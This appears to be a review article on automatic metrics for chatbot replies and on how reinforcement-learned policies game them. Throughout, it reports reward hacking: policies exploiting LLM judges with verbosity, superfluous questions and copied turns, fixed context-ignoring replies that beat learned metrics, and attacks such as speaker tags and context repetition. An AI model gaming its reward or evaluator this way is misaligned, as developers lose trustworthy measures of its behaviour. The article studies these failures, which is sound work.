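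In the cat example, these metrics would probably score A higher for mentioning shelters, which BLEU doesn't count. But D would probably do even better, because it contains "cat" and "hope". Liu and colleagues suggest that the averaging methods mostly measure whether two replies are on the same topic. In one of their examples, someone says they've never felt sadder, and the system replies that it is "just so happy for you". The embedding metrics gave this a high score, possibly because the reference reply contained "welcome", which appears in similar contexts to "happy". On Twitter, these metrics correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21 to 0.23.

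More advanced embeddings haven't eliminated such problems. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged good texts and checked whether scores fell. When they cut the ends off news summaries, the standard version of BERTScore did not fall as it should have. The lost information lowered recall, but the remaining text matched the references more closely, which raised precision. The researchers recommend giving recall more weight in such cases.

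That remedy is riskier in training, because a model can raise recall by saying more. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise pairs of answers and rewarded them for making the same points as human critics. In a check against 49 labelled critiques, recall was at least as accurate as F1 in every set-up they tried. They still trained with F1, partly because they found that rewarding recall tends to cause gaming.

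An LLM judge can compare whole replies rather than words. It would presumably recognise that "Would you adopt again?" and "Do you think you'll ever get another pet?" mean the same thing, and that the question about a car means something different. It would still give A a low score, because recognising paraphrases doesn't solve the one-to-many problem.

### Rewarding similarity to a human reply

Gandhi and colleagues tested an LLM judge's similarity score as a training target. They took 11,118 conversations from DailyDialog and cut each one at every turn, which gave 76,052 contexts with a known next reply. The policy started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which also served as the judge. The judge gave each reply up to 1 point for similarity in meaning and up to 1 point for completeness.

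They compared this reward with training on the log-probability of the real reply, which adjusts the model to give that reply a higher probability. They ran both methods with and without letting the model write out its reasoning before replying.

| Training | Judge reward, out of 2 | Mean log-probability of real replies | Human win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | −3.56 | 36.50% |
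| Judge reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability, no reasoning (supervised training) | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge reward rose throughout training, most when the model could reason first, but real human replies became less probable under the model. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, the starting model gave a typical token of a real reply a probability of about 1 in 35. After judge-based training with reasoning, that probability was about 1 in 27,000.

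Log-probability can drop without the replies getting worse. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of reply, so a policy that always gave one excellent answer would also assign low probability to different answers written by people. Reasoning could strengthen this effect, since a model that has just planned one reply is unlikely to write a different one.

The human comparison is therefore more informative. For each model, two annotators compared its replies with the real ones in 100 contexts, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply or called a tie. The judge-trained models didn't win a single comparison, although the model they started from had a win rate of 36.50%. Two annotators are few, but their personal taste is unlikely to explain a drop to zero. The 2.5-point difference between the two log-probability methods is too small to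 mean much with 100 contexts.

Gandhi and colleagues list the ways in which their policies exploited the judge:

- writing far too much
- needlessly confirming details of the conversation
- asking superfluous clarifying questions
- putting several alternative replies in parentheses
- repeating recent turns word for word, as reply D does

One model produced long monologues full of tangential worries, and another was overly polite and kept affirming what the other person said. Filters stopped some of the simpler exploits, and a reward based on length discouraged others, but new exploits appeared.

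The completeness score may help explain the verbosity. It measures recall, or how much of the reference reply's information the system included, not how much else it said. A policy that can't predict whether the person asked about another pet, the cat's name or the neighbours can score well by asking about all three. The similarity score should have discouraged this, but the small judge evidently didn't penalise additions enough.

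The reward measured similarity to a human reply, but it produced text that looked less human. A developer watching only for fake typos, lowercase and slang would have missed the gaming. Imitating human style is one way to game a human-likeness score, but a policy will learn whichever way its judge rewards most, and a small LLM judge may score thorough, polite answers like its own higher.

The exploits worked less well on the stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. This is encouraging, but the policies had never trained against Claude. Exploits developed for one judge often lose some of their effect on another, and training against Claude might have produced different exploits.

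Wang and colleagues provide a better test of whether the problem can be avoided. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a similarity reward, as a baseline for their Turing-test reward. They used a 397-billion-parameter LLM as the judge and instructed it to penalise content that the real reply didn't support. They first fine-tuned the model on real replies, and their training set-up also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one. When people tried to pick out the real user's message, they chose the model's message 50% of the time in chats with an AI assistant and 52% of the time in Reddit discussions, up from 49% and 41% before reinforcement learning.

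So a similarity reward can be harmless and even somewhat useful. It isn't clear whether the judge, the starting point or the penalties made the difference, because all three differed from those in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Limiting long replies also doesn't prevent every problem. *OdysSim* (2026), which describes models trained to simulate human behaviour, reports that responses became very short in two training tasks and that the policy manipulated its judge in a third. The developers suppressed both problems.

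### Why log-probability is harder to game

Log-probability has a mathematical property that judge rewards lack. Let h(r|c) be the probability that a person gives reply r in context c, and let π(r|c) be the model's probability for the same reply. For any reply,

log π(r|c) = log h(r|c) − log(h(r|c) / π(r|c)).

Averaging both sides over the replies that people actually give yields

average log π(r|c) = −H(h) − KL(h‖π).

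The average log-probability that a model gives human replies equals −H(h) − KL(h‖π). H(h) is the entropy of human replies, a measure of how varied they are, and KL(h‖π) is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) uses the same identity. The model can't change the entropy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible average is therefore −H(h), and a model reaches it only if it gives every reply the same probability that people do.

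Suppose people respond to the cat message with good wishes 50% of the time, a question 30% of the time and a condolence 20% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities gets an average of −1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One that offers good wishes 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time gets −1.26. A third model gives 90% of its probability to long monologues that no human would write, and divides the remaining 10% among the three kinds of reply in the human proportions. It gets −3.33 because the monologues leave less probability for the replies people give.

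The method is also harder to exploit because it measures the log-probability of a reply that a person wrote, which the policy doesn't choose. When a judge scores the policy's own replies, the policy can keep trying until it finds one that the judge overrates.

The version with reasoning retains most of this protection. If z is the model's reasoning, the probability of a reply is its average over all the reasoning the model might have written, which is too expensive to compute. Gandhi and colleagues therefore maximise a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

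log π(r|c) ≥ average over z of log π(r|c, z).

Training makes the real reply more probable given the reasoning before it, and makes reasoning more probable if it helped predict that reply. Wang and colleagues tried a variant without an additional supervised term, and it did worse than their similarity reward according to LLM judges, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on the details.

A different method, scoring a system's own text by its probability under a fixed language model, is much easier to game. In one test, He and colleagues made nonsense by joining random four-token sequences that are common in Wikipedia. Under GPT-2, an early language model, where a higher score is better, the nonsense scored −4.5 and real Wikipedia paragraphs scored −25.6.

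Even for real replies, log-probability can miss serious faults in a model. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that metrics of this kind never examine the text that the model itself produces. If a model matches people perfectly 90% of the time and writes gibberish the other 10%, its average log-probability per reply is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, below the maximum, though a user would notice the gibberish within a few minutes.

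A rise in log-probability can also come mostly from style. The reference reply in the cat example has 12 words. Suppose, for simplicity, that each is one token, that "another" and "pet" carry the content, and that the other ten are phrasing typical of casual conversation. Training might add 0.5 nats to the log-probability of each style token and 1.5 nats to that of each content token. The total gain is then

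10 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 8 nats.

Style accounts for 5 of the 8 nats, even though each content token improved three times as much. A model that learned only to sound like the people in DailyDialog would therefore get most of the gain. Reaching the maximum would also require predicting the content, but no real training run reaches it. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, supervised training raised the average from −3.56 to −1.72, but we can't tell from these averages alone how much of the improvement came from style. Reporting the gain separately for different kinds of token would help.

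When told about the missing cat, their best model replied, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." They present this as an example of empathy, and a person might well have said it. But the model has no cat, and its reply offers the user less than A does. Maximising log-probability makes a model resemble the people in its training data, which may not suit a user who wants truthful or practical help.

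### Comparing whole collections of text

Some problems only show up across many replies. A condolence followed by a question is a natural response to bad news, but not if a chatbot gives it every time. The policy described earlier that opened 94% of its stories with the same line had a similar problem. Corpus-level metrics can detect this kind of repetition because they compare thousands of system texts with thousands of human ones.

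Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE, the best known of these metrics, to capture two kinds of error. A system may write things that people wouldn't, or fail to write things that people would. With P for the distribution of human text and Q for the system's, the obvious measures are KL(Q‖P) for the first error and KL(P‖Q) for the second. But either becomes infinite if one side never produces something that the other does. MAUVE therefore compares each distribution with a blend of the two,

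R = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−5 · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−5 · KL(P‖R)). The points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The result is 1 if the two distributions are identical and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so MAUVE approximates the comparison. A language model turns each text into an embedding, an algorithm sorts the embeddings into, say, 500 clusters, and the metric compares how often human and system texts fall into each cluster. If 20% of people's replies landed in a cluster of follow-up questions and only 2% of a chatbot's did, the difference would lower the chatbot's score.

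Pillutla and colleagues had people compare web texts from eight versions of GPT-2. MAUVE's ranking of the eight versions correlated at 0.95 with people's ranking of how human-like the texts were, 0.86 with how sensible and 0.81 with how interesting. The researchers also tried to game an older metric, which only checks whether system text is as predictable as human text. They started each text with random tokens and chose the rest to bring its overall predictability to the human level. These texts scored almost perfectly on the older metric but only 0.06 out of 1 on MAUVE.

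Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, developed a corpus-level metric specifically for dialogue, the Fréchet BERT distance. A language model such as BERT embeds each context together with its reply. The metric then summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its embeddings. With subscripts h for human and s for system, the standard form of the distance is

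‖μₕ − μₛ‖² + Tr(Σₕ + Σₛ − 2(ΣₕΣₛ)^(1/2)),

although Xiang and colleagues print the first term without the square. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A smaller distance means greater similarity.

A metric should embed the context along with the reply. If it embedded only the replies, shuffling them among the conversations wouldn't change the score, even if a user who asked about a missing cat got an answer about train times.

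With embeddings from RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the distance ranked systems much as people did on six sets of rated dialogues, with Spearman correlations from 0.80 to 1.00. With BERT embeddings, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. These figures are less impressive than they look because they are for ranking systems, not replies, and some sets contained very few systems. One set had only four, so a random ordering would match people's ranking exactly one time in 24.

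The distance also depends only on means and covariances. If an embedding recorded only warmth, a chatbot that was gushing half the time and icy the other half could have the same mean and spread as people who are mostly in between, and its distance from them would be zero. When Pillutla and colleagues applied a Fréchet distance to GPT-2's texts, the score improved as the texts got longer, although long texts from such models tend to wander off topic. The texts' MAUVE scores correctly got worse with length.

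Pimentel and colleagues looked for weaknesses in MAUVE by altering human text and measuring how the scores changed. When they removed every "a", "an" and "the" from 2,500 web texts, the scores hardly changed, and the altered texts still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2's did. The scores changed more when they cut texts to a third of their length, removed all very common words, shuffled the words, or joined the first half of one text to the second half of another. They conclude that MAUVE's clusters reflect syntax and coherence more than surface features, which may be why it ranks fluent systems well. They also warn that people could game MAUVE by exploiting its insensitivity to some changes.

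Insensitivity to a style feature can be an advantage. If dropping articles doesn't change the score, a chatbot gains nothing by imitating people who text that way. But length, also a surface feature, did affect the score. Pimentel and colleagues also found that they could use the clusters to predict whether a text was positive or negative. Too much stock sympathy might therefore lower a chatbot's score, although they didn't test this.

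How well MAUVE detects damaged text depends heavily on which model supplies the embeddings. Tests by He and colleagues replaced ten tokens in each human text with random ones. With embeddings from GPT-2, MAUVE's default, this lowered the score by 1.3% when the damage was at the start of the text, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. GPT-2's embedding is taken from the last token and mostly reflects the text just before it. With RoBERTa, the score fell by at least 89% in all three positions. MAUVE did not reliably detect texts whose sentences were in the wrong order with either model, but it did with a third, ELECTRA. The half-and-half texts that Pimentel and colleagues created were probably easier to detect, because they also changed subject partway through.

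*ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports that such problems persist in recent work. Weaker embedding models gave the same machine-written texts a higher MAUVE score than a strong one did, and several popular embedding models discard everything after the first 75 to 256 tokens. That limit hardly matters for a single chat message, but in a long conversation it could leave most of what the chatbot said out of the score.

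A good correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out any of this. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports a test of MAUVE with embeddings that average the vectors of a text's words. The correlation with human ratings was at least 0.93, marginally better than with GPT-2's embeddings. Word order doesn't affect an average, so this version of MAUVE can't distinguish a sensible text from the same words scrambled. It ranked the systems correctly because, among those tested, the ones that chose words as people do also wrote better. A policy trained to reduce the distance could break that link. None of these researchers trained one, so their tests identify damage that the scores would miss, but not what training would produce.

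## Learned metrics that score whether a reply fits the conversation

A metric that compares replies with a recorded one penalises reply A for asking about shelters instead of another pet. Learned metrics can avoid this problem. They are neural networks that score how well a reply fits the context. Some are trained on people's ratings of replies, and others on real conversations mixed with replies that don't belong in them.

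### Learning from human ratings

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some from people and others from chatbots. Crowdworkers rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings to train ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model). ADEM also uses the reference reply, so it isn't reference-free. It converts the context, the system's reply and the reference reply into vectors c, r and g, and computes

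score = (cᵀMr + gᵀNr − α) / β.

Training adjusts ADEM's matrices M and N so that its scores match the human ratings as closely as possible. The constants α and β are set so that the scores start between 1 and 5. On replies held out from training, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for a version of BLEU.

Lowe and colleagues rebalanced the training data to stop ADEM from relying on reply length, a shallow cue. Raters tended to prefer short replies, which are often generic enough to suit many contexts.

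Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Re-evaluating ADEM* that ADEM scored the reply "fantastic! how are you?" above the real reply in 87% of conversations. Replies that repeated the context scored 3.03 on average, compared with 2.75 for real replies. Reversing the word order of a real reply raised its score almost half the time.

ADEM's formula helps explain why one reply could score so well. For a given context and reference reply, the formula reduces to a·r − b, where r is the vector for the reply being scored, a is another vector and b is a number. The further r points in the direction of a, the higher the score. If a points in much the same direction in most conversations, a single reply can score well in nearly all of them. This is plausible because ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies were bunched closely together.

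Sai and colleagues also did what was in effect best-of-n selection, searching 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest. The average ADEM score rose from 2.75 to 3.93. But annotators gave ADEM's top choices for 250 conversations an average rating of only 1.9 out of 5.

### Learning from replies that don't belong

Human ratings are expensive, and a developer may need new ones for each kind of conversation. Recorded conversations are much cheaper. Mehri and Eskenazi built part of their metric, USR, by training the language model RoBERTa to distinguish the real reply to a context (a positive) from a reply drawn at random from elsewhere (a negative). Another part of USR hides each word of a reply in turn and measures how well RoBERTa can guess it from the context and the remaining words. USR combines the parts using weights fitted to human ratings.

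A little mathematics clarifies what training on negatives rewards. Let h(r|c) be the probability that a person gives reply r in context c, and q(r|c) the probability that r appears there as a negative. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the ideal metric would output

h(r|c) / (h(r|c) + q(r|c)).

If the negatives are random, q is how common a reply is overall. Suppose people ask "Have you checked the shelters?" 100 times as often after hearing about a missing pet as they do in general. The ideal score for that question is 100/101, or 0.99. "What do you do for fun?" scores 0.5 if it is equally common in every context. Mehri and Eskenazi also expected USR to favour specific replies over generic ones, though they didn't use the formula.

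But specific replies aren't always good ones. If people said "cats always come back" mainly to owners of missing cats, this dismissive reply would also score close to 1.

The formula also leaves some scores undefined. People rarely repeat someone's message word for word, and random sampling almost never picks such a reply, so for reply D the formula is close to 0/0. A real network will still output a score, based on whatever cues worked in training. Shared vocabulary is one cue that works well, since real replies often mention the same things as the context and random ones usually don't. A metric that relies on this cue will give D a high score.

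Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, tested how much metrics depend on word overlap and related words. They asked annotators to write irrelevant replies using words from the context or words related to them. For a conversation about push-ups, one annotator wrote a reply suggesting pushing up the window. The researchers had trained their own metric, DEB, on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges. It classified 88% of replies correctly when the irrelevant ones were random, but only 67% when annotators had written them. Guessing would give 50%.

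Adding the harder negatives to DEB's training raised its accuracy on them to 93% without lowering its accuracy on random ones. Training only on the harder negatives made every metric worse at recognising random replies, and one fell from 75% to 60%. The harder negatives averaged 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the relevant replies, so a metric could have improved partly by learning to score longer replies lower.

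Developers later created negative examples by damaging real conversations in subtler ways. *FineD-Eval* (2022) describes DEAM, a metric whose negative examples include contradictions and confusion about who or what a word refers to.

In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) trained MAUDE with negative examples of two kinds. Some were irrelevant replies drawn at random from other conversations, and others were broken replies made by shuffling, dropping or repeating words in the real one. MAUDE learned to recognise the broken replies much better than the irrelevant ones. On its scale from 0 to 1, repeating words in the real reply lowered the score by 0.87 on average, but replacing the real reply with a random person's lowered it by only 0.29.

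MAUDE's scores also correlated at 0.73 with how inquisitive people found a conversation partner, but at only 0.11 with how well the partner seemed to listen and 0.10 with how human it seemed. A chatbot trained on MAUDE could therefore raise its score more by asking fluent questions than by paying attention to the user. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless proposed training chatbots on the metric as future work.

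### Training a chatbot on learned metrics

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, ran that experiment to see whether the metrics would hold up. Their policy was Blenderbot, a leading open-domain chatbot at the time. They trained it by reinforcement learning on six rewards:

- the part of USR that recognises real replies (retrieval)
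- the part of USR that predicts hidden words (masked words)
- the combined USR score
- MAUDE
- the Blenderbot language model, used as a metric
- ATT, a human-or-machine judge

They did this on three collections of conversations: DailyDialog, PersonaChat (strangers chatting in assigned characters), and Empathetic Dialogues (people discussing emotional experiences). Each run lasted 7,500 updates, and the algorithm they describe has no KL penalty. They ran each of the 18 combinations of metric and collection ten times, then examined the run with the highest reward.

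The policies almost always ended up with one of three strategies. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the best run settled on a fixed reply that ignored the context. In three it copied the context, sometimes with small changes, and in two it inserted words from the context into a template. The learned strategy outscored human replies in 15 combinations. The table gives a selection of the results, including the three combinations where it did not. The last column shows the results of submitting the context itself as the reply.

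| Metric | Conversations | Human replies | Learned strategy | Context as reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed reply) | 0.925 |
| USR, masked words | PersonaChat | 0.267 | 0.852 (fixed reply) | 0.794 |
| USR, combined | PersonaChat | 7.512 | 7.542 (copying) | 8.933 |
| USR, combined | DailyDialog | 7.904 | 7.091 (template) | 9.429 |
| USR, combined | Empathetic Dialogues | 7.611 | 7.240 (template) | 9.617 |
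| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed reply) | 0.921 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.951 | 0.933 (fixed reply) | 0.898 |
| Blenderbot language model | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.264 | 0.333 (fixed reply) | 0.358 |

On DailyDialog, the policy trained on MAUDE gave the same reply in 99% of conversations: "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one conversation, where a speaker had just mentioned a meeting with their superior about a request, MAUDE scored this reply 0.99, well above its average for human replies.

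Most of the other fixed replies are also typical human small talk. Ten of the 13 are more or less ordinary English, and six of those ask a question. On PersonaChat, two metrics led the policy to ask what the other person does in their free time, almost exactly what reply B asks the owner of the missing cat. On Empathetic Dialogues, one policy's most common reply was to say it was very sorry and ask what had happened.

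These replies are the clearest early case of a chatbot gaming a metric by imitating how people write. The policies learned friendly, interested-sounding phrases that people really use, but used them no matter what the other person had said. A question about free time is often a good one between strangers on PersonaChat, but it doesn't suit every message.

The other strategies look less human, but they fit how the metrics work. Copying from the context raises the masked-word score because RoBERTa can find each hidden word there. It also raises the retrieval score if that metric relies on shared vocabulary. The combined USR score rewards predictable wording and words from the context, and the DailyDialog template supplies both. For the missing cat, the template would produce something like "i'm not sure if i'd like to run away on sunday. i'll let you know if i do."

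Submitting the context as the reply easily beat human replies on USR's combined score in all three collections. The learned strategies beat human replies in only one collection, and only narrowly, so the score would look fairly robust if they were the only test. Reinforcement learning had missed a better exploit that required no training. When a policy fails to game a metric, this may only mean that the search wasn't good enough.

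A fairly high correlation with human ratings didn't prevent gaming either. USR's retrieval score had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings on PersonaChat, the highest of the six metrics there, yet it gave 0.977 on average to a fixed reply about loving music. Mehri and Eskenazi had expected such scores to favour replies specific to the context. Their argument may apply only to generic replies that people often give, which appear among the negative examples in the training data. The policy's reply was an awkward string that people would hardly ever write, so the training data probably contained nothing like it labelled as wrong.

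The experiment has some limitations. For DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, Deriu and colleagues report identical scores for human replies and for one of the chatbots on five of the six metrics. This may be a copying error, so the PersonaChat comparisons are safer to rely on. "Fixed reply" is also a loose description of the policies trained on Blenderbot's language model. Their most common reply appeared in 47% of conversations on Empathetic Dialogues but only about 1% on PersonaChat. Nobody rated the trained policies' replies, though people would probably dislike a chatbot that keeps asking about their car.

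The lack of a KL penalty probably made such extreme repetition easier, though a penalty is better at preventing gibberish than stock questions and condolences.

### Training a metric against attackers

In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already tried to build a metric that could withstand this kind of optimisation. Their metric, ATT (Adversarial Turing Test), learns to tell human replies from machine-written ones by training against a chatbot that is trained to fool it.

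They started with a judge that could recognise replies from DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit. In each round, they used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to raise the judge's score. They then trained the judge on the replies from that attack and all earlier rounds, so that it would still recognise the older attacks. Each new attack started from the original chatbot, because the early attackers wrote nonsense, including mock-biblical English, and were hard to train back into writing fluently.

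The developers also guarded against fixed replies, because attackers facing only the human-or-machine judge tended to find one pattern that worked in most contexts. They multiplied that judge's score by the score from a model trained to tell real replies from random ones, then took the square root. A reply that scores close to zero on either one therefore gets a combined score close to zero.

After about 30 rounds, ATT's accuracy stayed above 75% against every attacker it had trained on. It was 97% accurate against a system that copied a turn from the context, but an ordinary judge trained without attackers did just as well. On replies sampled from GPT-3, a much larger language model not used in training, ATT was 63% accurate and the ordinary judge 46%, compared with 50% for guessing.

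Of the finished metrics that Deriu and colleagues used to train Blenderbot, ATT failed by the widest margin. On DailyDialog, the policy's fixed reply was a jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and the word "freaking". It scored 0.435, while human replies averaged 0.0006.

The tiny score for human replies doesn't necessarily mean that ATT was sure a machine had written them. ATT learned from pairs. If u is the network's raw output, it gives the probability that reply a, rather than reply b, is the human one as

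e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Adding the same amount to both outputs doesn't change the formula's result, so training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, and only comparisons between them matter. ATT still does very badly on this comparison. If a human reply scored 0.0006 and the fixed reply scored 0.435, the formula would give a 99.9% probability that the fixed reply was the human one.

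The fixed replies that exploit ATT look less like the small talk that scored well on MAUDE and more like a caricature of people typing excitedly online. On Empathetic Dialogues, the reply agreed enthusiastically, put "SO SO" in capitals and misspelled "embarrassed". It scored 0.731, against 0.120 for human replies. The chatbots that ATT trained against may have written this way less often than Reddit users did, so capitals and typos would have been useful evidence of a human writer. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, ATT is a particularly direct case of a metric using surface style as a proxy for human-likeness.

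The result shows that a metric can withstand many rounds of attack and still fail against a new attacker, even one that uses the same general method. Several differences could have helped Blenderbot. ATT was trained on Reddit, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human ratings on DailyDialog and −0.10 on PersonaChat, so it may never have worked properly on those conversations. Blenderbot's replies before the attack also differed from those of the chatbots used in earlier rounds. Deriu and colleagues didn't separate these causes. A new attack on Reddit conversations would show how much of the failure came from the change of data.

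Blenderbot's attack also began after ATT had stopped learning, so ATT could not adapt to it. Training against attackers may work better as a continuing process, like Wolf and colleagues' repeated retraining, than as a way to produce a finished metric.

### Attacks on newer metrics

In 2022, Mehri and colleagues called robustness against gaming an under-researched area. Three years later, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, wrote that developers still did not routinely test new metrics for it. They built a set of about 20 attacks and applied them to 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. The attacks fall into four groups:

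- **Speaker tags:** adding a label such as "teacher:" or "user:" before the real reply.
- **Static replies:** giving the same reply in every context, such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?"
- **Ungrammatical replies:** removing, shuffling or repeating words in the real reply, or removing its punctuation.
- **Context repetition:** repeating the previous message, either alone or before the real reply.

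The idea for the speaker tags came from an earlier competition to write teachers' replies, where adding "teacher:" had raised scores from DialogRPT, a 2020 metric trained partly on Reddit upvotes and replies. Vasselli and colleagues left DialogRPT out of the attack tests because its overall score had almost no correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog (0.02) and little on Topical-Chat (0.18).

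They tested UniEval, a fairly small model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about replies, and several LLM judges that rated replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for DailyDialog. The column for agreement with people gives Kendall's correlation, which measures how often two rankings put pairs of replies in the same order. The other columns show how often an attack succeeded.

| Metric | Agreement with people | Speaker tags | Static replies | Ungrammatical replies | Context repetition |
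|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| Llama 2, direct | 0.42 | 32% | 10% | 11% | 40% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.51 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

The two GPT-4o rows come from the same model and differ only in how the researchers obtained the score. The direct version uses the whole number that the model writes. The weighted version uses the model's probability P(v) for each possible rating v and computes the average

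1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5).

The direct version agrees slightly better with people but is much easier to fool with speaker tags. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this weakness to ties. If a reply gets a 4 with or without "user:" in front of it, the judge hasn't ranked the real reply first. A tie is less worrying than a preference for the tag, since it doesn't reward a policy for adding one, but it doesn't reward removing one either. The weighted score can reflect a small drop in the judge's confidence that rounding would hide.

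Context repetition, which had worked well on USR, still fooled UniEval in 76% of the DailyDialog tests, but in only 4% of the Topical-Chat tests. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that repetition is easier to recognise in longer conversations and replies. Topical-Chat replies average 23 tokens, compared with eight in DailyDialog. But UniEval was also trained on data based on Topical-Chat, and a metric may be harder to fool on conversations similar to its training data.

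Choosing between versions of a GPT model only by their correlation with human ratings can favor the one that is easier to fool with the "user:" tag. Between the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.56, while the tag's success rate rose from 67% to 86%. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.42, and the tag's success rate fell from 75% to 19%.

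Stock small talk succeeds much less often with LLM judges than with ADEM. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" beat the real reply in 87% of conversations under ADEM, but succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time with the GPT models. The two tests used different conversations, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. A more inviting reply, "I don't know, what do you think?", beat or tied with the real reply in 30% of cases under the November version of GPT-4, but in only 2% under the January version and 4% under GPT-4o.

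All these LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The researchers also wrote their attacks in advance, whereas reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well with a particular judge. Of the behaviors Gandhi and colleagues saw in their 2026 experiment, Vasselli and colleagues' attacks include copying recent turns, but not asking needless clarifying questions or giving alternative replies in parentheses.

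## Metrics that judge whether a human wrote the reply

Developers can train a model to judge whether a person or a chatbot wrote a reply. The training needs no human ratings, only replies labelled by which of the two wrote them. A chatbot trained to raise this judge's score learns to pass as a person. That is the goal for a simulated user, but for a companion chatbot it is only a proxy for being good company.

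### Training a chatbot to fool a judge

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) trained two neural networks against each other, an idea borrowed from image generation. The generator wrote replies. The discriminator took the two previous messages and a reply, and output the probability that a person had written the reply, which served as the generator's reward. The discriminator was updated five times for every generator update, using new human and machine replies.

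Training on this reward alone broke down after a few hours. Once the generator got slightly worse, the discriminator could identify all its replies as machine-written, so they all received low rewards. A low reward shows that a reply was bad but not how to improve it. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating the adversarial updates with ordinary training on human replies, so the finished chatbot was not trained on the discriminator's score alone.

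Human raters compared replies from the adversarially trained chatbot and an earlier system on 200 items. They preferred the adversarially trained chatbot 62% of the time and the earlier system 18%, and the rest were ties. For short simulated conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. Chatbots of that period often gave dull, repetitive replies, so making them more human-like could easily make them better.

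Li and colleagues also trained a separate judge to evaluate the finished systems, but its scores were misleading. Their best chatbot, which was trained adversarially, fooled the judge 9.8% of the time. An ordinary chatbot that picked each word at random, according to the probabilities it had learned, fooled it 37.2% of the time, although some of its replies were incoherent, including one that consisted mostly of the word "objects". The researchers therefore also tested how easily a classifier could tell each system's replies from human replies chosen at random. The classifier was 95.2% accurate for the adversarially trained chatbot, but only 67.9% accurate for the one that picked words at random.

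They tested the judge on cases with a known right answer. For example, if both sets of replies come from people, a perfect judge should be right half the time, and if one set consists of random replies, it should always be right. Their judge's accuracy differed from the expected value by 19 percentage points on average. More recent judges can have similar weaknesses. *Limitation Learning* (2025) reports that a discriminator trained on film dialogue gave its highest rewards to replies made of a word and a question mark, and high rewards to a few nonsensical sequences.

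### Why the score depends on the chatbot

The previous section's formula for an ideal metric also describes an ideal human-or-machine judge, with the chatbot's probability π(r|c) taking the place of q(r|c), the probability for random replies:

h(r|c) / (h(r|c) + π(r|c)).

The judge therefore rewards whatever people do more often than the chatbot, whether or not it makes a conversation better.

Suppose 40% of people's replies to bad news include a thoughtful follow-up question, compared with 60% of a chatbot's. A judge based only on this feature would score a reply with a question at 0.4 and one without at 0.6. The chatbot could raise its score by asking fewer questions, even if users liked the questions. If people and the chatbot asked equally often, both kinds of reply would score 0.5, and the metric would not reward the chatbot for continuing to ask.

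This may explain why Li and colleagues' method improved quality so much. Their chatbot was worse than people at almost everything, so most of what the judge could reward was worth learning. A current model already writes relevant, grammatical replies, and a judge may distinguish them from human replies mostly by their style.

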